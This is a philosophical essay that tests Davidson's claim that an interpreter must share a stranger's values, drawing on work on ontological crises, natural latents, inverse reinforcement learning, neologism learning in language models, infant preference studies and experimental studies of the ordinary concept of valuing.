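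Distance is an even worse guide to what people value. A supporter who cheers a goal on television cares about something that happened in a stadium, and the stranger may prefer this hedge to any other because their grandmother planted it. An interpreter can find out which cause matters to someone by seeing what they do when the causal chain breaks. If the television signal fails, a supporter who wants the team to win will look for the score elsewhere, whereas someone who wanted an evening's entertainment may settle for a film.

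Verheggen accepts that the nearest-cause rule fails, and she thinks that merely adding a second creature doesn't help. Two lions can respond to the same gazelle and to each other, but this leaves open what they take the gazelle to be, and a creature on its own can get similar evidence by looking away and back, or by touching what it sees. Her solution is to require that the two can talk and that they understand either could be mistaken. If they come to a bare blackberry bush, one may say that they stripped it last week, and the other that they took a wrong turn and this is a different bush. They have to settle the matter between them, and on her view either has a definite bush in mind only through exchanges like this.

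Ludwig objects that people who can have this argument must already be thinking about bushes. He imagines Robin, an exact physical duplicate of an ordinary adult, who comes into existence by chance on a desert island. She seems to hunt for food, swears at a bare bush and arranges stones to spell HELP. We could interpret her much as we would the person she duplicates, allowing for her lack of a past. If a radically different interpretation fits her behaviour just as well, there should be a similar one for Friday, a duplicate of that person's best friend who has appeared on the other side of the island. When Robin and Friday meet and start talking, their ordinary interpretations will fit together, and Ludwig sees no reason why the radical ones should not. So if Robin's behaviour alone doesn't settle what she is thinking about, her conversations with Friday don't either.

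He gives no example of two radical interpretations that fit together, so a defender of Verheggen could reasonably ask for one. But the defender seems to have the burden of saying what conversation adds.

This dispute is about what gives thoughts their objects, but the claim on page 36 depends only on how an interpreter finds those objects. Someone watching Robin through a telescope would have to pick out the blackberries too to learn that she wants them. Robin would not have to notice the watcher, let alone talk to them. So the premise about common objects can still hold even if Ludwig is right about triangulation.

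### The berry, its colour or its sugar

An interpreter who has found the right object still has to work out which aspect of it matters. Quine's linguist could not tell whether "gavagai" referred to a rabbit or to its parts, because the two are always present together. The stranger at the hedge may want the berry itself, its sugar, or its colour, perhaps to make dye.

Davidson's remedy is to use John Stuart Mill's methods for finding causes. The interpreter looks for what is present whenever the stranger responds in a certain way and absent otherwise. She can speed this up by starting with the sweet red berry, which the stranger takes, and changing one feature at a time.

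| What the interpreter offers | If the stranger wants berries | If the stranger wants the colour | If the stranger wants the sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sweet white berry | Takes it | Leaves it | Takes it |
| A sour red berry | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |
| A red boiled sweet | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |

Each hypothesis predicts a different refusal, so three offers are enough to tell them apart. But a stranger who was happy with anything either red or sweet would accept all three, and the interpreter might conclude that neither colour nor sugar matters, until she offered a sour white berry. The stranger's beliefs can also mislead her. A stranger who wants sugar may refuse a sweet white berry because they think white berries are usually unripe, so she can let them taste it first.

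An interpreter can't use offers to find out whether a stranger wants a berry or a collection of attached berry parts, because nobody can supply one without the other. This indeterminacy seems harmless when inferring values, since no choice could ever depend on it. Features that merely happen to occur together are more troublesome, because the stranger's future choices could depend on the difference between them, even though the interpreter may have no occasion to separate them now.

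The interpreter can vary only the features that she can tell apart. Suppose the stranger sees ultraviolet light, as many birds do, and wants berries with a certain ultraviolet sheen. If the sheen is unrelated to colour or sweetness, her results will be erratic, and she may suspect that she is missing something. But if the berries with the sheen are also the sweet ones, her results will be consistent, and she will wrongly conclude that the stranger likes sweetness, as she does.

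This mistake matters for Davidson's argument because it makes the interpreter and the stranger look more alike than they are. An interpreter who tests only the features she notices will tend to find that other people care about those features, so some of the common ground she discovers may come from her choice of tests. Davidson could answer that nothing prevents her from buying an ultraviolet camera, and this seems right. She needs some way to detect the differences the stranger responds to, but she doesn't already have to share the stranger's way of classifying things.

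### A corridor with an extra place

An ultraviolet sheen is one extra feature in a world that the interpreter and the stranger otherwise divide up in the same way. Their concepts could differ much more. Ludwig points out that a creature can have a language that not everyone can interpret, since two speakers might share too few concepts.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied the problem in a single agent whose model of the world changes. He calls an agent's model of what states or things exist its ontology. For example, a machine that has learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an atom, leaving it unclear what the goal requires.

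In his simpler worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc translates the goal by matching each place in the new model to places in the old one. His program looks for mappings in both directions that let the agent use either model to predict the other's predictions about the effects of its movements and what it will see. If *U* gives the value of each old place and φ is the mapping from new places to old, the value of a new place *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)), averaged where φ is uncertain. The program found several solutions, and the table shows the best of ten runs. De Blanc considered only the goal of reaching the right end, and the last column applies his mapping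 to a different goal.

| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly because the agent can see when it is at the right end, and the end looks the same under both models. No such observation identifies the third place. In the old corridor it was two steps from the left end and one step from the right, but no place in the new corridor is both. The mapping favours the place one step from the right, but nothing in either model shows that the agent wanted this.

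An interpreter who tries to express a stranger's goals in her own concepts faces a similar task, since she has one model and the stranger has another. De Blanc's method does not need the two models to contain the same things, which gives some hope that translation could replace shared concepts. But it does need the agent's sensors and possible movements to stay the same, so the stranger with ultraviolet vision would already be a problem. De Blanc leaves open what to do when these change, and he describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

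### Concepts that are sure to carry over

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a more general result about which concepts an agent can count on being able to translate. The result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things. Each agent explains the connection between the two things by a latent, a variable that they do not observe directly. Temperature is an example. Two separate portions of a gas at equilibrium are connected because they have the same temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one portion by examining the other.

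Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whichever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if each of the two observable things alone is enough to reveal her latent. Temperature meets this condition because a thermometer in either portion of the gas can measure it.

The proof is short. Bob might use the first observable thing as his latent, since once he knows everything about it, he can learn nothing more from it about the second. Alice's latent must then be recoverable from the first thing alone and, by the same reasoning, from the second alone. Conversely, if Alice's latent is recoverable from each thing alone, it is information the two things share. Bob's latent has to account for everything they share, so it must include that information.

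The result also holds approximately. In one of their examples, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. She will nearly always get the same answer both times, and anyone who knows the coin's bias is left with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

At the hedge, the kind of bush is plausibly a concept of this sort. We can tell the kind from any handful of berries, and once we know it, we can learn little more about one handful from another. If the stranger and the interpreter make the same predictions about handfuls of berries, the interpreter can expect the stranger's concepts to contain something that corresponds to "blackberry". But people also value things for features that inspection can't reveal. A grandmother's wedding ring may look like every other ring in the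 shop, and berries from the hedge she planted may taste like any others. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such concepts can be translated, though they may be. It also assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about the two things, and they must still find out which words go with which latents.

### Paths through a maze

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when an observer ignores a difference in concepts. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. The reward function gives each state or action a number that represents how desirable it is to the agent. These programs usually assume that the agent knows how its surroundings work.

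In one example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She does not realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she likes fast food.

The experiment turned this story into mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The obstacles were dark blue blocks, some with light blue notches that a person could walk through. Simulated people either understood the notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either pink or yellow, which gave four scenarios. Each simulated person went through three mazes. In the hardest scenario, the person preferred pink but did not understand notches. Only one of the three mazes had a route to pink that didn't use a notch, so this person went to pink once and to yellow twice.

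Rane and colleagues compared two programs. The first inferred only the reward function *R* from a path ζ, using Bayes' rule and the true layout of the maze:

P(*R* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*) P(*R*)

The second inferred the reward function together with the person's own understanding of the layout, written *T̃*:

P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) P(*R*, *T̃*)

Both programs did well when the person understood notches. In the hardest scenario, the first program was confident that the person preferred yellow. The second correctly inferred that the person preferred pink, because of the one maze in which pink was accessible.

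The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 human participants, who judged whether each person understood notches and whether they preferred pink.

| Scenario | Participants who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Does not understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |

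The participants' inferences about preferences correlated at 0.970 with the second program's and at 0.757 with the first's. Each correlation is based on only four data points, one per scenario, so the results for the hardest scenario are better evidence. Most participants got that scenario right, and the program that ignored the person's understanding did not.

The experiment is less clearly about concepts. Someone who walks round a notch may have no concept of a notch or may simply believe that the block is solid, and they would take the same path either way. The observers also had a lot of help. The instructions told participants that some people might not notice the notches, and the researchers gave the second program the two possible understandings in advance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a hard-coded model like theirs would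 not be enough.

Most importantly for Davidson's premise, the observers did not share the concepts of the people they were watching. They could see the notches and had to allow for someone who couldn't, so they needed a way to represent that person's understanding. They had one because that understanding was simpler than their own. The mazes do not show what happens when the observer lacks a distinction that the other person makes.

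*Concept Alignment* (2024), a follow-up position paper by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, argues that humans and AI systems must align their concepts before they can attempt to align their values. Other evidence suggests that concepts can be partly aligned, and that closer alignment helps more. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023) collected people's value judgements about short descriptions of actions, along with judgements from people and several language models of how similar the actions were. Artificial agents learned the values more safely and generalised better when their representations were closer to people's. This indicates that shared concepts help agents learn values, which is a weaker claim than that they are necessary.

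### Learning a concept from the other side

An observer who lacks a concept that the other agent uses may be able to learn it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without human games. They searched its internal activity for patterns that represented concepts, and kept the concepts that another program could learn and that contained something absent from human games. They then showed four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen to regroup on the other side.

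The grandmasters were better at finding AlphaZero's choices after studying its moves. The study had only four players, all among the best in the world. They also shared the board, the rules and the aim of winning with AlphaZero, so the study supports the view that people can learn new concepts when they already have the objects in common. It does not show how well they would learn without a common aim.

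Language models present a different obstacle, because they may use our words differently than we do. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and proposes new words for both to use. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of one kind of answer, such as single-sentence answers. Then they asked the model what the word meant.

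The model gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. This sounded wrong to the researchers, but they tested it by asking for "a lack answer". Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. For both models, "lack" works as a request for brevity, which English speakers would be unlikely to guess.

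The researchers tested other proposed meanings in the same way, by putting each one in place of the new word and measuring how much of the trained change in behaviour it reproduced. On average across seven simple concepts, the new words produced 92 per cent of the change, the models' longer explanations 83 per cent, and their first synonyms only 25 per cent. The explanation of one word, which made the model use "like" very often, produced only 32 per cent.

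Substitution is close to what a radical interpreter does when she tries out a translation, and it works even if the translation makes no sense to her. But she must be able to recognise the behaviour she is trying to reproduce. Hewitt and colleagues could count sentences, but a translation of a word for something they could not measure or judge would be much harder to check.

*SEMASIA* (2026), a collection of the internal representations of many vision models, suggests that we should not expect artificial systems to arrive at shared concepts automatically. It reports that the models' representations become similar, but only imperfectly, and contrasts them with human representations, which have had to serve communication with other people. Conversation, which Verheggen emphasises, would then have the more modest role of helping to explain why people's concepts tend to match. *SEMASIA* also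 describes mismatched representations as a source of noise that hinders mutual understanding.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) proposes a map for translating between two agents' representations of a situation, so that one agent can work out the other's beliefs and desires within its own model. Other recent methods assume that more is shared from the start. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives all agents the same list of values and the same functions for scoring how well something serves each value, but lets them differ in how important each value is to them. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends inferences like those in the mazes to people acting together, and relies on shared intuitive knowledge of how relationships affect what people do. If these methods succeed,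 they will show how much an observer can learn once the concepts match, but not that the concepts have to match.

### Translation instead of shared concepts

A translation between two sets of concepts can often substitute for shared concepts. De Blanc's agent kept its goal after changing its model of the corridor, and the observers of the mazes worked out the preferences of people who saw the blocks differently. Neither case required one side to adopt the other's concepts.

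Translation still requires the two parties to have something in common. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines a sound translation as a map that links different symbols, such as "red" and "rubrum", to the same objects. De Blanc's mapping depended on what the agent could see and do, and Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee depends on two agents making the same predictions. If an interpreter could not detect anything the stranger responds to, even with instruments, they could not test one translation against another.

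Davidson's second premise is therefore sound if it means that the interpreter must be able to identify the things the stranger responds to and notice the differences among them that affect the stranger's behaviour. It does not show that she must have had the stranger's concepts from the start, or that every concept will translate without loss. She could also run every test at the hedge even if she disliked all berries.

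## Whether the same object must be valued in the same way

An interpreter who enjoys red berries holds one out to the stranger, who looks at it, grimaces and pulls away. If she knows that the stranger takes it for an ordinary berry, she can conclude that the stranger dislikes it. She doesn't need to assume that the stranger likes anything she likes.

The obvious objection to moving from shared objects to shared values is that the interpreter and the stranger have to agree about what is in front of them, but not about whether it is nice. The interpreter can work out from the stranger's beliefs what the stranger is recoiling from, and from the recoil that the attitude is hostile. Davidson says on page 36 that the berries must cause the stranger to think and want much what they cause the interpreter to think and want. The objector accepts this for thinking but sees no reason to accept it for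 wanting.

Davidson could answer that the interpreter cannot know what the stranger believes before she knows what the stranger wants. He could also argue that a thought is about berries only if it plays a certain part in the thinker's feelings as well as their reasoning.

### Working back from preferences to beliefs

Whether the recoil shows a dislike of berries depends on what the stranger believes. A stranger who loved berries would also pull away from one with a wasp on it, or from one they thought the interpreter had poisoned. In "Expressing Evaluations" (pp. 26–33), the interpreter works out beliefs like these from preferences, so she can't already know them when she starts working out the preferences.

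The point about the order in which the interpreter gets her evidence is fair, but it would support shared values only if the preferences she started from had to resemble her own. The formula for working out probabilities shows that they don't. Suppose the interpreter hopes the red berries will be ripe tomorrow, and the stranger dreads it exactly as much, perhaps because ripe berries bring wasps.

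| | Desirability of "The berries will be ripe tomorrow" | Desirability of its negation | Probability that they will be ripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | 1 | −3 | 3 / (1 + 3) = 0.75 |
| Stranger | −1 | 3 | −3 / (−1 − 3) = 0.75 |

Both are 75 per cent sure that the berries will be ripe. Reversing the sign of every desirability leaves every probability unchanged, so an interpreter using the procedure would attribute exactly her own beliefs to a stranger who hated everything she liked by the same amount. The test for "not both" would still work, since it only requires that a sentence and its negation never fall on the same side of a tautology. Rain would still raise the probability of the same sentence, and she would still translate it as "It is raining". The calculation doesn't rule out such desires, though it leaves open whether anyone could intelligibly have them.

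The same arithmetic shows that the interpreter must get the direction of the stranger's preferences right at the start. If she recorded every preference the wrong way round, she would get all the beliefs right and all the values backwards, and she could not detect the mistake from the probabilities. Davidson asks only that preferences be "open to observation" (p. 30). He relies on the "sturdy connection between preference and choice" (p. 26), which is probably enough to correct this particular mistake. If she had recorded that the stranger hated ripe berries, and then saw the stranger put berries in the sun to ripen and eat them all, she would know something had gone wrong.

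So she needs to recognise whether someone is for or against a thing. The objection leaves out this requirement because it assumes the recoil is self-explanatory, but she can meet it without being for the same things herself.

### The part a sentence plays in someone's life

Davidson's other answer is the argument from the role of sentences. He argues that a sentence the interpreter uses to say what a stranger thinks should play a similar part in both their lives. If the thought that there are red berries nearby cheers the interpreter up but makes the stranger miserable, we might wonder whether the interpreter has found the right sentence.

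There can't be a general requirement that a sentence that cheers up an interpreter must also cheer up everyone else who understands it. If there were, she could never translate it for anyone whose tastes differed from hers, and Davidson himself says that disagreements about what we cherish are among the interesting cases (p. 71). Lillehammer gives the example of Harry, who has a sweet tooth and prefers ice cream to pickled eels, and Andy, who prefers the eels. Although their preferences differ, both are plainly thinking about eels.

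Lillehammer also notes that desires can agree in two ways. Harry and Andy might each want eels for himself, or they might both want Andy to have the eels. They could have opposite tastes and still agree completely about who should get what. He reads Davidson as requiring some agreement of both kinds, while allowing people to want different things for themselves. This makes Davidson's position more plausible, because an interpreter who loves berries may well agree that a stranger who hates them should be given something else. But it doesn't answer the objection, because an interpreter who wanted the stranger to be miserable could understand the recoil just as well.

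Perhaps, then, a sentence's role consists only of the inferences it supports. On page 68, Davidson imagines a speaker who sincerely tells us that castor cures a dread disease called pollux. We would also credit him with believing that dread diseases exist and that some disease is curable. The speaker might miss one of these consequences, but if none of his beliefs about disease were true, we would have no reason to think he was talking about disease. A poisoner who hoped that pollux would spread would draw the same inferences as a doctor, and the poisoner's plans would depend on them.

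The word "dread" is harder to explain by inference alone. Someone who had never feared or minded anything could learn which diseases other people call "dread", but we might doubt that he understood what he was saying. This suggests that a speaker needs to fear some things to understand "dread", though not necessarily the same things we fear.

Davidson states the requirement most carefully on page 69, where he says that we cannot attribute an attitude to someone while supposing that it plays a radically different role in their thoughts from the one it would play in ours if we shared it. The final condition is important because it lets an interpreter attribute an attitude she does not share. If she says that the stranger loathes red berries, the loathing should affect the stranger as it would affect her if she loathed them. She would expect the stranger to avoid the hedge, turn down a slice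 of berry pie and be pleased when a late frost killed the blossom. She can check these expectations while still loving berries herself.

On this reading, the role of a thought includes feeling and behaviour, as Davidson wants, but the interpreter and the stranger can still like different things. It is less clear that this reading fits what he says two pages later, on page 71, where a correct interpretation must make the objects of the other person's attitudes "the objects of corresponding attitudes of our own". He adds that this is a matter of degree, and that there is a question about what it means for two attitudes to correspond. If it means that the interpreter must largely want what the stranger wants, the argument from roles doesn't establish it. If it means that her wants and the stranger's must work in the same way, the argument is good, but then the recoil is no problem for either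 side, because the interpreter understands it from her own tendency to recoil from what she dislikes.

### Crackers and broccoli

The claim on page 36 is about the causes of attitudes: the same objects lead the interpreter and the stranger to want similar things. But when she reads the stranger's recoil, she relies on a similarity in the effects of their attitudes, since dislike makes both of them pull away. People can be alike in how they show their likes and dislikes even if they like very different things.

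Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested whether infants would give someone the food she liked or the food they liked themselves. The study included 81 infants aged about 14 months and 78 aged about 18 months. Each infant had 45 seconds to try a bowl of goldfish-shaped crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and 93 per cent preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods, looking delighted with one and disgusted with the other for about ten seconds each. For half of the infants she liked the crackers, and for the other half she liked the broccoli. She then put her hand out, palm up, midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

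An infant who assumed that everyone had the same tastes would give her crackers no matter which food she had enjoyed. One who only wanted to keep the crackers would give her broccoli both times. The table includes only the infants who gave her something.

| Age | Food the experimenter liked | Infants who gave her food | Infants who gave her the food she liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Crackers | 18 | 13 (72%) |
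| 14 months | Broccoli | 8 | 1 (13%) |
| 18 months | Crackers | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| 18 months | Broccoli | 26 | 18 (69%) |

The 14-month-olds mostly gave the adult crackers, whichever food she had enjoyed. The 18-month-olds usually gave her the food she had enjoyed, even when they didn't want to eat it themselves. They had identified the object, seen the adult's attitude to it, and attributed to her a desire they didn't share, which is what the objector says an interpreter can do.

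The numbers are small, particularly for the younger group, because more than two thirds of the 14-month-olds gave the experimenter nothing. The most striking figure in the table comes from eight infants. Eighteen months was also not a clear threshold. When Repacholi and Gopnik divided the older group at its median age, 50 per cent of the younger half got the broccoli case wrong, which is no better than chance, compared with 8 per cent of the older half.

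The older infants' success could also be explained in other ways. They might have remembered which food went with the smile and tried to bring the smile back. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that younger infants could have done the same and didn't, and that the infants were more intrigued by the disgust, which made them laugh. The infants might also have thought the experimenter was only pretending to like broccoli, but she really ate it, and kept a neutral expression when she asked for more. These answers seem reasonable, although a 14-month-old may also be worse than an 18-month-old at remembering which food went with which face.

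Repacholi and Gopnik explained their result by proposing that children treat conflicts between their own desires and other people's as evidence that preferences differ. *The Child as Econometrician* (2014) offers a more precise version of this explanation. Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to reason about desires*, investigated whether training could teach younger infants that preferences differ. If children do learn this from evidence, they start by guessing that others share their tastes and later give up that assumption.

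The evidence on when this happens is mixed. Hobbs and Spelke (2015) call the broccoli experiment seminal, but say that two bodies of research suggest conflicting accounts of how children come to understand preference and desire. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* (2021) includes a version of the task in which the adult always enjoys the food the child likes less. A child who merely wanted to keep the crackers would pass this version, so success on it is weaker evidence than success on both halves of the original. Influential findings about toddlers can also fail to replicate, which is a more general reason for caution. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated a famous study of whether toddlers understand false beliefs, with 160 children and two of the original authors on the team, and found no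 evidence for the original result. That study was about belief and measured where children looked, so the failed replication doesn't count directly against the broccoli experiment.

### What the infants and the adult still shared

The infants had to know what a delighted face and a disgusted face meant. The experimenter avoided words like "yummy" and "yucky", so they had little to go on besides her face and her "Mmm!" and "Eww!". An infant who thought a wrinkled nose meant pleasure would have given her the wrong food.

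Repacholi and Gopnik mention a possible origin for this knowledge. Newborns copy facial gestures, and some psychologists, including Gopnik, think they do this by matching the face they see to the feeling of their own. If so, an infant may recognise another person's disgust partly by knowing what it is like to make that face. This would fit Davidson's view that we start from our own case when we interpret others. But the infant would be drawing on her own case for the connection between disgust and a wrinkled nose, not for a view about broccoli.

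An interpreter could probably manage without sharing the stranger's facial expressions, if she had time to learn them. Suppose the stranger's people wrinkle their noses when they are pleased. At first she would think they disliked all their favourite foods. Then she would notice that they took second helpings of the foods they wrinkled their noses at, and walked miles to get them. She would learn to read the wrinkled nose by relying on a more basic assumption, that people tend to seek what they like and avoid what they dislike.

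It is much harder to see how she could do without assuming that the stranger tends to seek what they like and avoid what they dislike. If they had no such tendency, she would have no reason to call these states likes and dislikes. This counts in favour of the constitutive claim, but only for the connection between liking and seeking, which is part of what we mean by "liking". It does not restrict what the stranger likes.

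Davidson would not regard the infants as counterexamples, since he allows for disagreement about particular things against a background of agreement. The infants had plenty of that background, because they had played a game of give and take with the experimenter beforehand and lived among people who, like them, enjoyed food and company. So the experiment shows that an interpreter can correctly attribute a value she doesn't share, but not that she could do this for every value at once. It does count against any version of the claim on page 36 that applies to each object separately.

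### When we approve of what someone values

Most people readily accept that someone else likes broccoli, but they may be less even-handed about moral values. The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder, who published "The Ordinary Concept of Valuing" in 2009, asked whether people's own moral judgements affect what they say others value. Kauppinen (2006), in *Lovers of the Good*, describes two of their studies and disputes their conclusion.

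One study used two stories about a man called George. In each story, he has a moral belief and desires that go against it. He wishes he could get rid of those desires, and he feels guilty when he acts as he believes he should.

| What George believes he should do | What makes him feel guilty | What people said, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Favour his own race | Favouring his own race | He values racial equality |
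| Treat all races equally | Helping other races at the expense of his own | He does not value racial discrimination |

The two Georges have the same structure of beliefs, desires and guilt. If people had judged by that structure alone, they would have said that the second George values racial discrimination, just as they said that the first values racial equality. Instead, they seem to have given the guilt more weight when it pointed towards something good than when it pointed towards something bad.

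The other study varied the judges rather than the story. Susan grew up in a religious family and became an atheist at college. She now believes premarital sex is acceptable and wants to have it with her future husband, but she feels guilty about it and wishes she didn't. Knobe and Roedder gave this story to a Mormon Bible study group and to people in a Manhattan park. The Mormons, who thought it good to refrain from premarital sex, said Susan valued refraining. The people in the park, who thought refraining was neither good nor bad, said she did not.

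Susan's case is better evidence in one respect, because everyone read the same words. The two Georges differ in what they believe and feel guilty about, and readers may know things about racists and egalitarians that make one story more believable than the other. But Mormons and people in a Manhattan park differ in more than their view of premarital sex. For example, the Mormons may have known more people who left a religion and later returned.

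Knobe and Roedder concluded that moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of valuing. They thought an object's goodness was neither necessary nor sufficient for someone to value it, but that it carried some weight, much as a tie-breaker does. If they are right, a claim that someone values racial equality is partly a claim about racial equality itself.

Kauppinen accepts that we are more likely to say that someone values a thing if we value it ourselves, but denies that this shows what makes the statement true. A doctor who knows that flu is going around will be quicker to diagnose it in a patient with a fever, yet the truth of the diagnosis depends only on whether the patient has flu. Similarly, our opinion of racial equality could affect what we say about George even if the truth of what we say depends only on his psychology.

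Kauppinen explains the results by the principle of charity. The stories leave out most of what we would want to know about George, and readers fill the gaps in the way that makes best sense of him. They can easily imagine that the first George has met people of other races and begun to feel that his upbringing was wrong. Kauppinen compares him to Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in the runaway slave Jim but can't bring himself to do it. The second George's guilt is much harder to explain. The best explanation Kauppinen can suggest is that a secret neo-Nazi group is manipulating George's emotions by arranging for everything he does in the name of equality to end in suffering. Most readers won't think of that, and will treat the guilt as a quirk that has little to do with the rest of him.

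Kauppinen suggests testing this by asking the same people whether George probably feels bad when he sees someone in serious pain, whatever their race, or probably has doubts about his moral beliefs. If Kauppinen is right, the people who attribute these attitudes to George should also be the ones who say that George values equality. Kauppinen also considers whether people avoid saying "he values discrimination" because it sounds like approval. He doubts that this explains the results, and expects that they would be the same if researchers first reminded people that someone can value terrible things.

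Kauppinen's distinction between what influences a judgement and what makes it true seems right, and the studies as he describes them don't show that goodness is part of the concept. But his explanation helps Davidson less than it might appear to. One of his reasons for relying on charity is that any normal person has probably learned that it is wrong to kick a man on the ground. This is a reason to expect ordinary human beings to share our basic values, but not to expect the same of a stranger whose history and nature we know nothing about.

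Susan's case also shows a risk in using our own values to fill the gaps. The Mormons and the people in the park had the same evidence and came to opposite conclusions about her. If what Susan values depends only on her psychology, they can't both be right. Davidson says that the best interpretation an interpreter can devise is as objectively correct as can be, even though the interpreter reads her own beliefs and standards into the other person's mind (p. 70). He could reply, probably rightly, that neither group had enough evidence to reach the best interpretation, since all they had was a short story. But they would improve on their answers by finding out more about Susan, for instance whether the guilt fades after a few months, or whether she would advise a younger sister to wait. Davidson would add that we could not understand her advice unless we already shared a good deal with her. But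 we could understand it without agreeing with her about premarital sex.

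## What choices reveal when only rationality is assumed

An interpreter might try to do without shared values by assuming only that the stranger is formally rational, meaning that their preferences and beliefs are consistent. This assumption puts no limit on what the stranger wants, so even someone who consistently prefers nettles to berries satisfies it. If this assumption were enough, an interpreter who loathed everything the stranger loved could still learn the stranger's values by watching their choices.

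Computer scientists have studied this possibility because they would like machines to learn what people want without anyone having to write it down. The results they have proved depend heavily on whether the observer already knows how the agent turns preferences into choices.

### Finding a reward that fits

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward function and the program searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning, the method in the maze experiments, infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The observer knows which states the agent can be in, which actions it can take, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how steeply the agent discounts later rewards. She also knows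 the agent's policy, the rule that assigns an action to each state, and has to infer only the rewards.

Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition like this, for every action *a*:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here *R* lists the reward in each state, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹*R* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows policy π. P_π and P_a give the probabilities of reaching each next state under the policy and under action *a*. The condition therefore requires that the agent can never expect to do better by taking action *a* once and then returning to its policy.

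If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. A stranger who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls solutions like this silly, but no amount of watching can rule them out. To deal with this, Ng and Russell picked, from all the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible way to choose a reward, but it adds no evidence that the choice is right.

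### Changing the surroundings

Amin and Singh argue that some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the second set is the first shifted and rescaled. They also set aside the agent who cares about nothing, because such an agent could behave like any other.

Watching an agent in only one environment leaves an ambiguity that does matter. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It might care only about *x*, or it might also like a square *y* and pass through it when it is on the way. An observer can find out which by moving the walls. Suppose she moves them so that *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4. If the agent now heads for *y*, she learns that it likes *y* and something about how much.

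Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose the agent's surroundings can recover its rewards to any accuracy. She first finds the best state through a knockout tournament in which the agent chooses between pairs of states, then finds the worst through a second tournament. She places each remaining state on a scale between the two, much as Ramsey did with prizes. To do this, she offers the agent a choice between staying in that state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and changes the odds to halve the uncertainty about the state's position each time.

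The observer can run the tests for all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,024 states, the two tournaments take ten rounds each, and seven rounds of gambles are enough to place every other state to within a hundredth of the scale, for a total of 27 experiments.

Real experimenters can't rearrange the world so freely. Amin and Singh tested a simulated maze of 100 squares in which only the walls could be changed. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze got the value of at least one square wrong by more than 5. Amin and Singh propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

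### Choosing A 88 per cent of the time

Amin and Singh's agent never makes a mistake. Many other models allow for mistakes with a softmax rule, under which an agent is more likely to choose better options but sometimes chooses worse ones. With two options, the rule is:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = sensitivity × (reward of A − reward of B)

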